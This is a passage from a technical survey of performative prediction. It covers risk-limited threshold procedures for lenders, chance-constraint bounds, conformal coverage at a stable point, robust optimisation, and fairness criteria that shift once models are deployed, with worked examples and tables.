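| 0.25 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | None |

If the filter's direction stays the same, retraining behaves accordingly. At α = 0.2, the length rises from 1 and settles at 1.38. At α = 0.3, it rises to 1.43, 1.75, 2.11, 2.71 and then 5.38. By then the data have moved so far that no filter in that direction meets the constraint.

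Zhu and Han's example response function is α(r) = 1/(a + br). They call it increasing, but it falls as r grows. The distance moved, r/(a + br), does increase, and levels off at 1/b. A feasible filter therefore exists whenever m is greater than 1/b and the permitted set includes long enough filters. If b is less than √a, the weaker condition m ≥ 2/√a − b/a is enough (own derivation). This analysis, like the paper's model, applies the same shift to benign and harmful prompts. Filtering would be easier if benign prompts did not move.

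Their simulation shows the filter's weights settling down, but they don't report how often the deployed filter breaks the constraint.

### A smooth bound and a primal-dual method

Simonetto (2024), in *Flexible Optimization for Cyber-Physical and Human Systems*, uses a different approach, based on the Lagrangian. In the main example, a building's operator gives each office a set temperature and a range around it, and the occupants choose a temperature within that range. Their choices are the data, and they depend on what the operator offers. The constraints limit how far temperatures stray from a reference and how much they differ between neighbouring offices.

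An indicator has no useful gradient, so Simonetto replaces it with an exponential. For a constraint h ≤ 0 and any u > 0, exp(h/u) is above 1 whenever h is positive, and never negative. Its average is therefore at least the probability of violation, and the *Chernoff* constraint

E[exp(h/u)] ≤ p

implies P(h > 0) ≤ p under any distribution, including the induced one. This is an ordinary induced constraint of the expectation type, and smooth if h is. Simonetto then runs the primal-dual method of Wood and Dall'Anese, which leaves out the shift term and settles near a stable point of the smoothed problem. Each step takes one sample instead of 130 or more.

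The replacement uses up some capacity, and the amount depends on u. In the city, the margin above average traffic has to be u ln 20 + 0.005/u (own calculation).

| Method | Margin | Road and rail at the stable point, each | Cost | Share of days short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance constraint | 0.164 | 0.776 | 0.603 | 5% |
| Chernoff, best u (0.041) | 0.245 | 0.830 | 0.689 | 0.7% |
| 130 scenarios, typical | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.8% on average |

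The best u depends on the standard deviation, which the planner may not know. With u = 1, the margin would be 3 units. But a small u makes the exponential steep, which makes convergence harder to guarantee. The convergence theorem requires the sensitivity of the Lagrangian's gradient to traffic, multiplied by ε, to be below the curvature. At the best u, this sensitivity is about 20 times as high as with the city's linear constraint. The scenario method needs no such tuning and no gradients with respect to the data.

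Each scenario solution also has a finite-sample guarantee for the previous round's distribution, whereas the primal-dual method has no guarantee until it converges. Even then, Simonetto clips and penalises the multipliers, either of which can leave a permanent violation. The Chernoff bound limits the probability of violating each constraint separately, so limiting the probability of violating at least one of several constraints requires dividing p among them.

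Simonetto's experiment has seven offices, with p = 0.2 and u = 1.5. Because the exponential is convex, the Chernoff constraint can hold only if the average of h is at most 1.5 ln 0.2, about −2.4. The largest average constraint values reported for the primal-dual solutions lie between −0.45 and 0.02, so these solutions don't satisfy the Chernoff constraints (own calculation). They may still meet the 20 percent limit because the bound is conservative, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

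The method also requires people to choose a new temperature at every step, which Simonetto considers unreasonable. An alternative version uses a model of their choices instead, and its error bound grows in proportion to the model's Wasserstein error. An optional last step moves the result to the nearest decision that meets the constraints for every choice within the ranges. This guarantee holds under any shift in behaviour because it doesn't depend on the distribution, but it limits what the operator can offer. The fully robust solution left three of the seven offices with no choice of temperature, while the primal-dual solutions gave every office a range of about one degree either way.

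## Keeping every deployment within the risk limit

In the last section, the city stayed within its 5 percent limit in every round by adding a margin for the traffic that each new decision would attract, but the planner had to know the exact distribution of traffic. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in a procedure that needs only samples. The procedure starts from a threshold known to be safe and loosens it step by step, and with high probability every threshold it deploys stays within the limit. A bound on cumulative violation is a weaker guarantee, because rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it.

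### A threshold that only loosens

The decision is a single number q. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of default is at most 1 − q. At q = 1 it approves practically nobody and has no losses, and lowering q approves more people. Each applicant's loss must lie between 0 and 1, vary continuously with q, and never rise when q rises and the data stay fixed. A loss of 1 for an approved applicant who defaults, and 0 for everyone else, meets these conditions once the jump at the cut-off is slightly smoothed. The lender's 5 percent limit on defaults among approved applicants doesn't, because raising q can turn away good borrowers and so raise that rate. The lender would have to limit approved defaulters as a share of all applicants instead (own observation).

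Let R(q, q′) be the expected loss of threshold q′ on the data that q induces. The lender has to keep R(q, q) at or below a limit α. After deploying qₜ₋₁, it draws n applicants and computes, for every lower candidate q,

V(q) = measured loss of q + c + τ(qₜ₋₁ − q).

The confidence width c covers sampling error. The last term allows for the applicants' reaction and grows with the size of the change in threshold. The lender deploys the lowest threshold q with V(q) ≤ α, or keeps qₜ₋₁ if no lower threshold passes.

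The lender can measure the loss at a lower threshold only if it knows how the applicants it currently rejects would have repaid, which it usually never learns. In Li and colleagues' credit example, applicants who miss the threshold go to a human reviewer. That would supply some of the missing outcomes, but only for those the reviewer approves (own observation).

### Why each threshold is safe

The proof needs a bound, ε_ℓ, on how much the loss changes with the deployed threshold. For any fixed threshold, the distribution of its loss moves by at most ε_ℓ in Wasserstein distance per unit change in the deployed threshold, so its average loss also moves by at most ε_ℓ per unit. If the loss changes by at most K per unit change in the data, ε_ℓ is at most Kε. For a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, ε_ℓ also depends on how many people are close to the cut-off, as L_P did in the last section.

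Let q* be the threshold at which the true risk on the old data plus the allowance equals the limit:

R(qₜ₋₁, q*) + τ(qₜ₋₁ − q*) = α.

The lender doesn't know q*, but it is fixed before the lender draws the new samples, so the confidence width applies to it. With high probability, the measured loss at q* is therefore at least R(qₜ₋₁, q*) − c, which makes V(q*) at least α. Since V rises as q falls, no threshold below q* passes the test, and the lender chooses a threshold of at least q*. At any such threshold, the true risk on the old data plus the allowance is at most α.

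Deploying qₜ then raises its risk by at most ε_ℓ(qₜ₋₁ − qₜ), so

R(qₜ, qₜ) ≤ α − (τ − ε_ℓ)(qₜ₋₁ − qₜ).

This is at most α if τ is at least ε_ℓ. If the procedure takes at most N rounds and each has a failure probability of δ/N, the probability that all the thresholds are safe is at least 1 − δ.

The published proof applies the confidence width at qₜ, but qₜ was determined by the same samples, and a bound that holds for a fixed threshold may not hold for one chosen after seeing the data. A lemma by Li and colleagues avoids this problem for the risk alone. Including the allowance in that lemma, as above, fixes the proof (own derivation).

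The city can use the procedure if it builds q units each of road and rail and counts the days on which it is short. Here ε_ℓ is about 2. Starting from q = 1 with τ = 2 and exact measurements, the city lowers q by about 0.025 per round at first. q falls to 0.876 after five rounds and 0.787 after eleven, approaching the self-consistent value of 0.776, and the city never exceeds the 5 percent limit. Re-solving from old data leads to the same value but exceeds the limit along the way.

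Safety requires the allowance only when reactions to a decision raise the risk. The city can do without it, because less road attracts less traffic, so each reduction makes the data more favourable. With τ = 0, the city would reach 0.780 in three rounds and still stay within the limit (own calculation). The lender needs the allowance because a looser cut-off puts approval within reach of more people who can game the score.

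### The stopping rule and its price

A safe procedure could stay at q = 1 forever, so Li and colleagues also ask that the final risk be within Δα of the limit. The procedure stops as soon as a round lowers q by no more than

Δq = (Δα − 2c)/(2τ).

When the algorithm stops, the true risk on the old data plus the allowance is at least α − 2c, because the test added c and the measured risk may have been too high by up to another c. The allowance is at most τΔq, and the applicants' reaction can lower the risk by at most τΔq. The final risk is therefore at least α − 2c − 2τΔq, which equals α − Δα.

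Suppose the target tightness Δα is 0.1, the confidence width is 0.02, τ is 0.5, and the thresholds span a range of length 1. Then Δq = (0.1 − 0.04)/1 = 0.06. Every round before the last lowers q by more than 0.06, so the lender samples from at most 17 deployments. If the total failure probability is 0.1, each deployment gets 0.1/17. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives the two-sided width

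c = √(ln(2 × 17/0.1)/(2n)),

so c = 0.02 takes about 7,290 applicants per deployment. The table shows what happens with other choices (own calculation).

| Allowance τ | Width c | Smallest step | Most deployments | Samples per deployment | Most samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 17 | 7,290 | 124,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 25 | 3,450 | 86,000 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 34 | 8,150 | 277,000 |
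| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 50 | 3,840 | 192,000 |

Doubling τ halves the smallest step and doubles the maximum number of deployments. Each deployment also needs about 12 percent more samples, because the same failure probability has to cover more deployments. A lender that changed its threshold monthly might need almost three years instead of a year and a half. A wider c requires fewer samples but more deployments, which makes it a poor choice for a lender with plenty of applicants.

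These are worst cases. A single round can lower q by as much as (α − c)/τ. With α = 0.3 and c = 0.02, that is 0.56 at τ = 0.5 and 0.28 at τ = 1. Inequalities sharper than Hoeffding's also reduce the sample size. But if Δα is no larger than 2c, the stopping rule has no solution, and the lender has to stay at the safe threshold.

### When the allowance is too small

The guarantee assumes that τ is at least ε_ℓ, but the lender doesn't know ε_ℓ. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to judge its likely size and choosing τ high enough to cover it. Past deployments can show that applicants react more strongly than the lender assumed, but they can't rule out a stronger reaction to the next change.

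If τ is too small, the risk can exceed the limit by (ε_ℓ − τ) times the step. A step is at most α/τ, so the risk is at most ε_ℓ/τ times the limit (own derivation). If τ is half of ε_ℓ, up to twice the permitted number of applicants may be approved and then default. The first steps are the most exposed to this error, because the measured loss is close to zero near the safe threshold and the allowance is almost the only thing that limits how far the lender moves.

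The procedure also can't undo a mistake. If a step raises the risk above α and the next samples show this, no lower threshold passes the test, so the algorithm keeps the current one. It then stops and returns that threshold because it hasn't changed. A primal-dual method would instead raise the multiplier. With this procedure, the lender needs a separate rule for returning to the last safe threshold, which works if the population has no memory (own observation).

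The published algorithm has no way to tighten the threshold. This matters even if τ is large enough, because the allowance covers only the shift that the lender causes, not the outside drift that Lee and Zrnic describe. In a recession, for example, defaults would rise at every threshold. Slow reactions are also a problem, because if the lender samples before applicants have adjusted to the last change, it measures a risk that is too low and loosens the threshold again.

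### The credit-default experiments

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on the credit data that Perdomo and colleagues had used, which covers about 150,000 borrowers, 10,000 of whom had a serious delinquency. They trained a logistic model on 1,500 borrowers with a serious delinquency and 1,500 without, then ran the experiment on a subset of the rest, 43.2 percent of whom were delinquent. They simulated the borrowers' reaction by assuming that everyone who could get under the cut-off by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 would do so, without changing their chance of delinquency.

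The loss is 1 for a delinquent applicant whom the model approves automatically. (The printed formula reverses this, but the intended meaning is clear from the text.) The risk limit is 0.3, the tightness is 0.082, the failure probability is 0.1, and each round has 2,000 applicants. The confidence width comes from the central limit theorem, so the guarantee is approximate at this sample size.

For this reaction, ε_ℓ is at most the share of delinquent applicants times the highest density of their predicted risks. A 20-bin histogram gives a highest density of 3.20, so the bound is 0.432 × 3.20 = 1.38. With τ = 2, the final risk was between 0.218 and 0.3 in practically every run. The same was true over 1,000 random splits of the data with τ = 1, which is below the bound. The failure rate rises above 10 percent somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, and Li and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity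 that matters in practice may lie in that range. The bound of 1.38 uses the density at the most crowded part of the risk scale, where the threshold may never move far.

The limit is very loose. When 43.2 percent of applicants are delinquent, a loss of 0.3 over all applicants means approving 69 percent of the delinquent ones (own calculation). The experiment shows that the procedure can approach a limit without crossing it, but it provides little evidence about limits a lender would choose, where c would be large compared with α.

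A second experiment uses the unbalanced data, in which 6.4 percent of applicants are delinquent, and gives each delinquency a random cost between 0 and 1. It limits the average of the worst 10 percent of losses (the conditional value at risk) to 0.25. The theory requires τ to be ten times as large as ε_ℓ here, because a shift in the losses could fall entirely within the worst tenth. Since ε_ℓ is at most 0.205, that means τ of at least 2.05. With 10,000 applicants per round, the runs ended inside the target range of 0.13 to 0.25.

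This test is close to one on the ordinary average loss. Fewer than 10 percent of applicants have any loss, so the average over the worst tenth is ten times the ordinary average. Approving everybody would give a worst-tenth average of 0.32, so the limit is again loose (own calculation).

### Coverage at the stable point

Performative Risk Control protects the lender while it moves toward its final threshold. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study what a lender can guarantee at the stable point where retraining settles. *Conformal prediction* replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes, and uses fresh data to make the sets large enough to contain the true outcome with, say, 90 percent probability. It scores each of m fresh cases by how badly the model fits it. The set for a new case contains every outcome whose score is no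 higher than the ⌈0.9(m + 1)⌉-th smallest of these m scores.

Mahrous and Di Pietro measure the feedback in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let L bound the total variation per unit change in the predictor. If retraining stops at distance r from the stable point, and the lender calibrates the sets on fresh data from that last deployment, they cover the outcome at the stable point with probability at least

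0.9 − Lr.

The calibration guarantees 90 percent on the deployed predictor's own data, and moving to the stable point's data changes the probability of any event by at most Lr. With L = 0.5 and r = 0.04, the guarantee on the stable point's data is 88 percent.

Getting close to the stable point takes more data when the feedback is strong. Suppose a borrower defaults with probability a + Lθ, where θ is the predicted probability. The stable prediction is a/(1 − L), so an error of 0.01 in estimating a becomes 0.01/(1 − L) at the stable point. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so keeping the final error the same takes 1/(1 − L)² times more samples than without feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the price of performativity. It is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method whose sets exclude at least some outcomes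 can avoid it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a related trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

At L = 1 the penalty becomes infinite, and Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that informative sets with guaranteed coverage at the stable point are impossible. Their proof compares two populations in which, except near 0 and 1, the outcome's probability is slightly higher than predicted in the first and slightly lower in the second. The first population's stable point is therefore close to 1 and the second's is close to 0. Yet at any one deployment the populations differ so little that n samples aren't enough to distinguish them, and the only informative set that is valid for one is almost always wrong for the other.

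The impossibility result applies to guarantees about the stable point. Fresh calibration gives the current predictor 90 percent coverage for any value of L, as long as people react to the predictor and not to the prediction sets. A lender with L above 1 could therefore stop retraining, calibrate the current predictor, and have valid sets (own observation).

The boundary at 1 also depends on units. Suppose a loan loses either nothing or 10 thousand dollars, θ is the predicted average loss in thousands, and the probability of a loss is 0.5 + 0.2(θ − 5), kept between 0 and 1. Then L is 0.2, and by the convergence theorem for the smooth case, retraining with squared loss should converge quickly. But each retraining sets θ to 5 + 2(θ − 5), doubling its distance from the stable point at 5 (own calculation). If outcomes are measured from 0 to 1 instead, the same population has L = 2.

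Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated normally distributed outcomes, with L between 0 and 0.7, to find the sample size at which coverage falls at most 2 points short of 90 percent. That size is roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97, or about 200 samples at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. They also added a reaction to the credit data and found that sets calibrated on historical data fell well below 90 percent coverage as manipulation grew. Retraining followed by fresh calibration kept coverage close to 90 percent, but the intervals were markedly wider.

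Mahrous and Di Pietro say their result differs from Performative Risk Control because a limit on average loss doesn't generally give coverage. It does if the loss is 1 when the set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, which is one of the losses Li and colleagues give as examples. A larger difference is that the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to the rounds before calibration. With the conformal method, the lender needs no allowance τ, but it must know L to calculate how far coverage at the stable point might fall short.

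### Optimising against the worst nearby distribution

Robust optimisation protects against a shift in a different way. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, start from the problem that a lender sees only a limited and possibly noisy sample of the population. They look for the model whose loss is lowest on the worst distribution within a given distance of that sample. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution P, and the Lagrangian turns the limit on its distance into a price:

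E[ℓ(θ; Z)] − κ(θ)W(P, P̂), with Z drawn from P.

P̂ is the sample, W is the average squared distance that the data must move to turn P̂ into P, and κ is the adversary's penalty per unit of W. The adversary maximises this expression and the lender minimises the result.

Unlike the Lagrangians in earlier sections, this one relaxes the limit on the adversary's distribution and includes no safety constraint on the decision. A model trained this way can therefore still break the lender's default limit. Raising κ keeps the adversary closer to the sample and makes the model less robust, whereas raising λ in a primal-dual method penalizes constraint violations more heavily.

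The adversary's problem can be solved separately for each applicant, because each data point moves to the worst place nearby. If the loss rises by *a* for each unit a point moves, the point moves by *a*/(2κ) and the penalised loss rises by *a*²/(4κ). In each round, the lender deploys a model, collects a sample, moves every point this way, and then either retrains fully on the moved points or takes one gradient step.

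Wang and colleagues prove that both versions converge to a robust stable point, with the distance shrinking by at least a constant factor per round. Their condition for full retraining is simplest when κ is constant and the loss is linear in the data:

εβ/γ + β²/(2κγ) < 1 (own simplification).

The first term is the condition for ordinary retraining. The second arises because the adversary, too, reacts to the deployed model. It shrinks to zero as κ grows and the adversary becomes weaker. With small enough gradient steps, only the first term has to be below 1. If the algorithm finds the adversary's points only approximately, it converges to a neighbourhood of the stable point.

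They also bound the distance between the robust stable point and the robust optimal point, but their bound grows with κ, even though a large κ brings back the ordinary problem. The ordinary bound of 2L_zε/γ is better, and it holds here too. The adversary never moves a point by more than L_z/(2κ), where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the robust loss changes no faster than the original one (own derivation).

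The simulation uses the same credit data, with three features that applicants shift by −εθ. Full retraining converged within 20 rounds at every sensitivity from 1 to 100, and within three at sensitivities of 1 and 10. Gradient descent was slower and began to oscillate at a sensitivity of 100. Wang and colleagues trained the models on perturbed data and compared their accuracy after applicants reacted. Robust training was more accurate than ordinary training at every positive sensitivity they tried, but less accurate when applicants didn't react.

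They attribute this advantage to decisions that hold up better on different data. The robust model's accuracy also rose with sensitivity. They say this happens because the classifier pushes applicants into positions where the two classes are easier to separate, but in their model every applicant moves by the same amount in the same direction, which leaves the classes exactly as separable as before. The rise must therefore come from the position of the classifier's decision boundary (own observation). They report losses and accuracies but set no limit on defaults.

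Robust optimisation can enforce a limit if the lender applies it to the constraint. Among all loss distributions within Wasserstein-1 distance ρ of the measured one, the highest average loss is the measured average plus ρ, as long as that is at most 1. The test in Performative Risk Control is therefore a robust constraint with radius τ(qₜ₋₁ − q), plus the width for sampling error (own derivation). This radius grows with the size of the change, whereas κ(θ) depends on the candidate model but not on the one in force, so it doesn't let the adversary shift the distribution further when the lender makes a large change.

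## Fairness criteria met in training and broken in deployment

The methods described so far aim to keep a measured quantity within a limit after deployment. When that quantity is a fairness criterion, deployment can also change its meaning. Suppose a school uses a model to identify pupils likely to fail and gives them tutors. If the tutoring works, some of the flagged pupils pass, and in the new data they look like mistakes by the model.

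### Three group criteria

*Demographic parity* requires a model to flag the same share of each group. For the lender, this means equal approval rates.

*Equal true positive rates*, also known as equal opportunity, requires the model to flag the same share of people with the outcome in each group. *Equalized odds* also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that the model flags the same share of people without the outcome in each group.

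*Calibration* requires a risk score to mean the same thing in each group. Of the people with a score of 0.75, about three quarters should have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a model that only flags people or doesn't, the counterpart is *equal predictive values*: flagged people have the outcome equally often in both groups, and so do unflagged people. (A model can rarely meet all these criteria at once, a problem for the next section.)

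All three are induced constraints. But demographic parity depends only on the features of the people the model assesses, while the other two also depend on their outcomes.

### How a useful prediction changes the measure

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, study models that inform a decision to help someone or intervene. Let h be the probability that a person receives help, r₀ their chance of a bad outcome without it, and r₁ their chance with it. Their chance of a bad outcome is then

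(1 − h)r₀ + hr₁.

Among people with the same features, the observed rate is this expression averaged over any other factors that affect both the decision and the outcome.

The result assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, so helping one pupil doesn't affect another. It also assumes that the population stays the same, both in its features and in how people would fare with and without help. Only h changes, because decision-makers can now see the predictions.

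Under these assumptions, demographic parity still holds after deployment, since the model flags the same people. True positive rates and predictive values depend on the expression above, so they generally change with h. If either measure was equal across the two groups in training but changes by different amounts in each, the model no longer meets that fairness criterion in deployment.

In one of Mishler and Dalmasso's simulations, a model predicts from income whether a loan applicant will become a homeowner. In training, it meets the fairness criterion of equal predictive values for both groups. Lenders then approve more of the low-income applicants in the poorer group. If they approve all of them, 81 percent of these applicants become homeowners, up from 45 percent. The model had predicted that they wouldn't, so the share of its negative predictions that prove correct falls from 55 to 19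 percent in this group and stays at 55 percent in the other (own calculation from their parameters). This large violation of the criterion occurs because the loans helped the poorer group.

### Did the system become unfair?

Suppose nobody receives help before deployment. In group A, 40 of 100 people would have a bad outcome, and the model flags 30 of them and 10 other people. In group B, 20 of 100 people would have a bad outcome, and the model flags 15 of them and 5 other people. After deployment, everyone flagged receives help, which averts 60 percent of the bad outcomes among flagged people in A and 20 percent in B.

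| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 30/40 = 75% | 12/22 = 55% | 15/20 = 75% | 12/17 = 71% |
| Bad outcomes among the flagged | 30/40 = 75% | 12/40 = 30% | 15/20 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Bad outcomes per 100 people | 40 | 22 | 20 | 17 |

The model still finds three quarters of the people in A who would have a bad outcome without help, as it did before. Its true positive rate fell because 18 people in A avoided a bad outcome and dropped out of the calculation, so the model now seems to overlook people in A. The rate no longer measures what it did in training, and it would be zero if help always worked.

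This example still contains a real inequality, but it is against B. Help does much less for people in B, even though the observed rates make B look like the favoured group.

This is a problem for the primal-dual methods, because their multiplier step uses the constraint as measured on the current deployment. In earlier sections, that protected the constraint from errors in the gradient. Here it would enforce equal observed rates, which is the wrong target. One way to restore equal observed rates is to flag only 12 of the 20 people at risk in B, which withholds help from three people who need it and lowers B's observed rate to 55 percent (own calculation).

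A fairness criterion met in training can still hold after deployment, however. If the model flags a share p of the people at risk and help averts a share a of the bad outcomes among those flagged, the observed true positive rate becomes p(1 − a)/(1 − pa). Two groups that start with the same p keep equal rates if a is also the same in both (own derivation). Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, therefore overstate Mishler and Dalmasso's result when they write that meeting such a criterion in training necessitates violating it after deployment. Equalized odds is harder to preserve because it also requires equal false positive rates, and every averted outcome turns a true positive into a false positive. When bad outcomes are more common in one group, the groups' false positive rates rise by different amounts even if help works equally well in both.

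### Judging the model by outcomes without help

Mishler and Dalmasso's remedy is to define fairness by *counterfactual outcomes*, here the outcomes people would have without help. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires the groups to have equal error rates when predictions are compared with these outcomes. In the example, the counterfactual true positive rate is 75 percent in both groups before and after deployment. This rate can't change as long as the population stays the same, because the decision to help someone doesn't affect how they would have fared without help.

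The distinction also matters in training if the historical data include people who received help. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) simulates a school district where 40 percent of minority pupils and 20 percent of majority pupils would fail without a tutor. Of the pupils who would fail, 60 percent in the minority and 40 percent in the majority already have a tutor. A model trained to have equal error rates on the observed outcomes learns to treat pupils whom a tutor kept from failing as low-risk. If tutoring always works, the model identifies only 38 percent of the minority pupils who need a tutor and 52 percent of the majority pupils who do (own calculation from the paper's parameters). If the district then follows the model, fewer minority pupils who need a tutor get one than before.

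*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) shows that correcting a model for fairness on observed outcomes can create an inequality. In the paper's simulated data, help cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 90 percent, and 71 percent of one group receives it but only 40 percent of the other. The model starts with the same counterfactual error rates for both groups, and a standard correction then equalises the observed ones. Among people who would have a bad outcome without help, the model's score fell short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in both groups before the correction. Afterwards the shortfall was 0.58 in the group that received more help and 0.64 in the other, so the corrected model understates risk most in the group that had already received less help.

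Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so estimating counterfactual error rates takes three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: each person's observed outcome is the one that belongs to the decision they received.
- *Positivity*: people of every kind had some chance of receiving no help.
- *Ignorability*: among people with the same recorded features, the decision to help was unrelated to how they would have fared without help.

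The data must include the decisions, the outcomes, and enough features to make ignorability plausible. The method of Mishler and colleagues fits one model to predict the risk a person would face without help and another to predict the chance of receiving help. It then corrects the predicted risks using the outcomes of people who received no help, giving more weight to those who had been likely to receive it. The error of this *doubly robust* estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the estimate can be accurate even when both models are somewhat inaccurate. To make an existing model fair, the method randomly changes some of its predictions, with probabilities that depend on the group and the original prediction. A linear program finds the probabilities that give the lowest error within the fairness limits.

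Positivity is easiest to satisfy before deployment. In the example, everyone flagged receives help once the model is deployed, so the new data include no flagged people who went without it, and nobody can check whether the counterfactual rates are still equal. Mishler and colleagues point out that ignorability is more plausible when the model's predictions largely drive decisions. But as decisions follow the predictions more closely, fewer flagged people go without help, and positivity becomes harder to satisfy (own observation).

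Counterfactual criteria also don't measure whether help works. In the example, they would give the same result even if help averted every bad outcome in A and none in B.

### Forecasting the change in inequality

Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, propose asking instead whether deployment will widen or narrow the inequality that people care about. They call this *prospective fairness*. In the example, that inequality might be the gap in bad outcomes between the groups, which falls from 20 to 5 per 100 people. By that measure the system reduces inequality, even though the gap in true positive rates grows.

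The forecast uses data from before deployment and a description of the planned policy. For each group, it adds up three factors multiplied together, over every combination of features and decision:

- how often people with these features had a bad outcome after this decision in the past
- how common these features are in the group
- how likely the new policy is to make this decision for people with these features.

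This calculates part of the induced distribution without deploying anything. Methods that learn the distribution map from deployments can't do that, but they don't need such strong assumptions about cause and effect.

| | Counterfactual criteria | Prospective fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes to estimate | Without help | Under every decision the policy will make |
| Past decisions | Everyone had some chance of no help | Some similar people received each planned decision |
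| Unrecorded influences | None that affect both the decision and the outcome without help | None that affect both the decision and any of the outcomes |
| What must stay the same | Features, and how people would fare without help | Features, and the effects of every decision |
| Knowledge of the future policy | Not needed | A model of how staff will use the scores |

In Zezulka and Genin's toy model of an employment service, the gender gap in long-term unemployment depends on how the service allocates places in a support programme. People with care obligations are more likely to stay unemployed, and 60 percent of women have such obligations, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The service can place 40 percent of jobseekers in the programme, which lowers their risk of long-term unemployment by 20 percentage points. At first it allocates places at random, and the gender gap is 12 points.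 If it gives the places to those at highest risk, as in Flanders, the gap falls to 4 points. If it concentrates on people at medium risk, as Austria's employment service proposed, the gap rises to 17 points, because many women with care obligations are considered too high-risk to help. Both policies use the same risk scores, so a fairness test of the scores can't distinguish between them.

Their 2024 study applies the method to Swiss administrative data on people who became unemployed in 2003. They estimate how well six programmes work for each jobseeker, then simulate different ways of allocating places to 32,148 jobseekers. The table shows long-term unemployment when places are allocated in order of risk score, highest first, and each person gets the available programme estimated to work best for them.

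| Scores and number of places | Women | Men | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual allocation in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Scores with equal true positive rates | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal true positive rates, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The fairness constraint makes women's scores more like men's, which understates women's risk and gives them fewer of the places in effective programmes. The increase from 3.9 to 4.1 points is too small to be strong evidence, since the study doesn't account for uncertainty in the programmes' estimated effects. The comparison between ordinary and constrained scores is more informative, especially with more places, where the gaps differ by 2.1 points. But the result with more places also assumes that the programmes would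 work as well at five times their size. They wouldn't if, for example, training helps one jobseeker mainly by moving them ahead of another.

A forecast of the gap isn't enough to choose a policy. If the service in the example stopped helping group B, the gap would shrink from 5 per 100 people to 2, but three more people in B would have a bad outcome (own calculation). Zezulka and Genin don't claim that any single measure of inequality is right, and they report overall unemployment alongside the gap.

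### When people change their features

Both remedies assume that the population's features stay the same, so they don't cover the lender's applicants who close credit lines to improve their scores. When features change, even demographic parity can fail.

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, compare a classifier trained only for accuracy with one trained for both accuracy and fairness. Neither can use group membership in its decisions. People can misreport their features up to a limit, called the manipulation budget, but misreporting doesn't change their true outcomes. The authors prove that when each classifier applies a cut-off to a single score, the fair classifier becomes less fair than the ordinary one for some range of manipulation budgets if and only if its cut-off is higher.

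This happens because manipulation has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. If everyone can raise their score by 15 points, a cut-off of 70 accepts the same people as a cut-off of 55 would without manipulation. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 10, and average 60 in the advantaged group and 50 in the other. The gap in acceptance rates is largest at a cut-off of 55, halfway between the averages, and shrinks as the cut-off moves either way. The ordinary classifier uses a cut-off of 60 and the fair one uses 70 (own example).

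| Points everyone can add | Gap, ordinary cut-off of 60 | Gap, fair cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 points | 14 points |
| 5 | 38 | 24 |
| 10 | 34 | 34 |
| 15 | 24 | 38 |

The fair classifier reduced the gap by rejecting people just above the old cut-off, most of whom belong to the advantaged group. They are also close enough to the new cut-off to get over it by manipulation. If the fair classifier had lowered the cut-off instead, manipulation wouldn't have reversed the order.

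Estornell and colleagues also prove that some degree of emphasis on fairness raises the cut-off whenever the gap peaks below the most accurate cut-off, as it does here. The more selective classifier can also become the more accurate one, because fewer unqualified people can reach its cut-off.

They tested this on three datasets covering criminal recidivism, law students' bar exam results, and crime in US communities, with groups defined by race. For single features, the fair cut-off was higher in every plotted law-school and recidivism case except one, where the groups barely differed. They then used all the ordinal features with logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, and with two fair-learning algorithms that enforce the criterion through an approximate Lagrange multiplier. Reversals were common on the law-school and crime data for every combination of criterion,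 classifier and algorithm, but infrequent on the recidivism data. The main text shows the size of the gaps only in charts. An optimisation algorithm computed how people would change their features, so the results don't include anyone's actual response to a classifier.

*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) states the reversal without the condition that the fair classifier be more selective, so the result sounds more general than the theorem allows. It also argues that keeping the fairness constraint secret leads to the rejection of qualified people.

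Features can also change without gaming. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, model borrowers whose credit scores rise after they repay and fall after they default. When they reapply, the lender uses the same cut-offs, and approval rates change because some who defaulted now fall below them. A fairer policy can be better for the lender as well.

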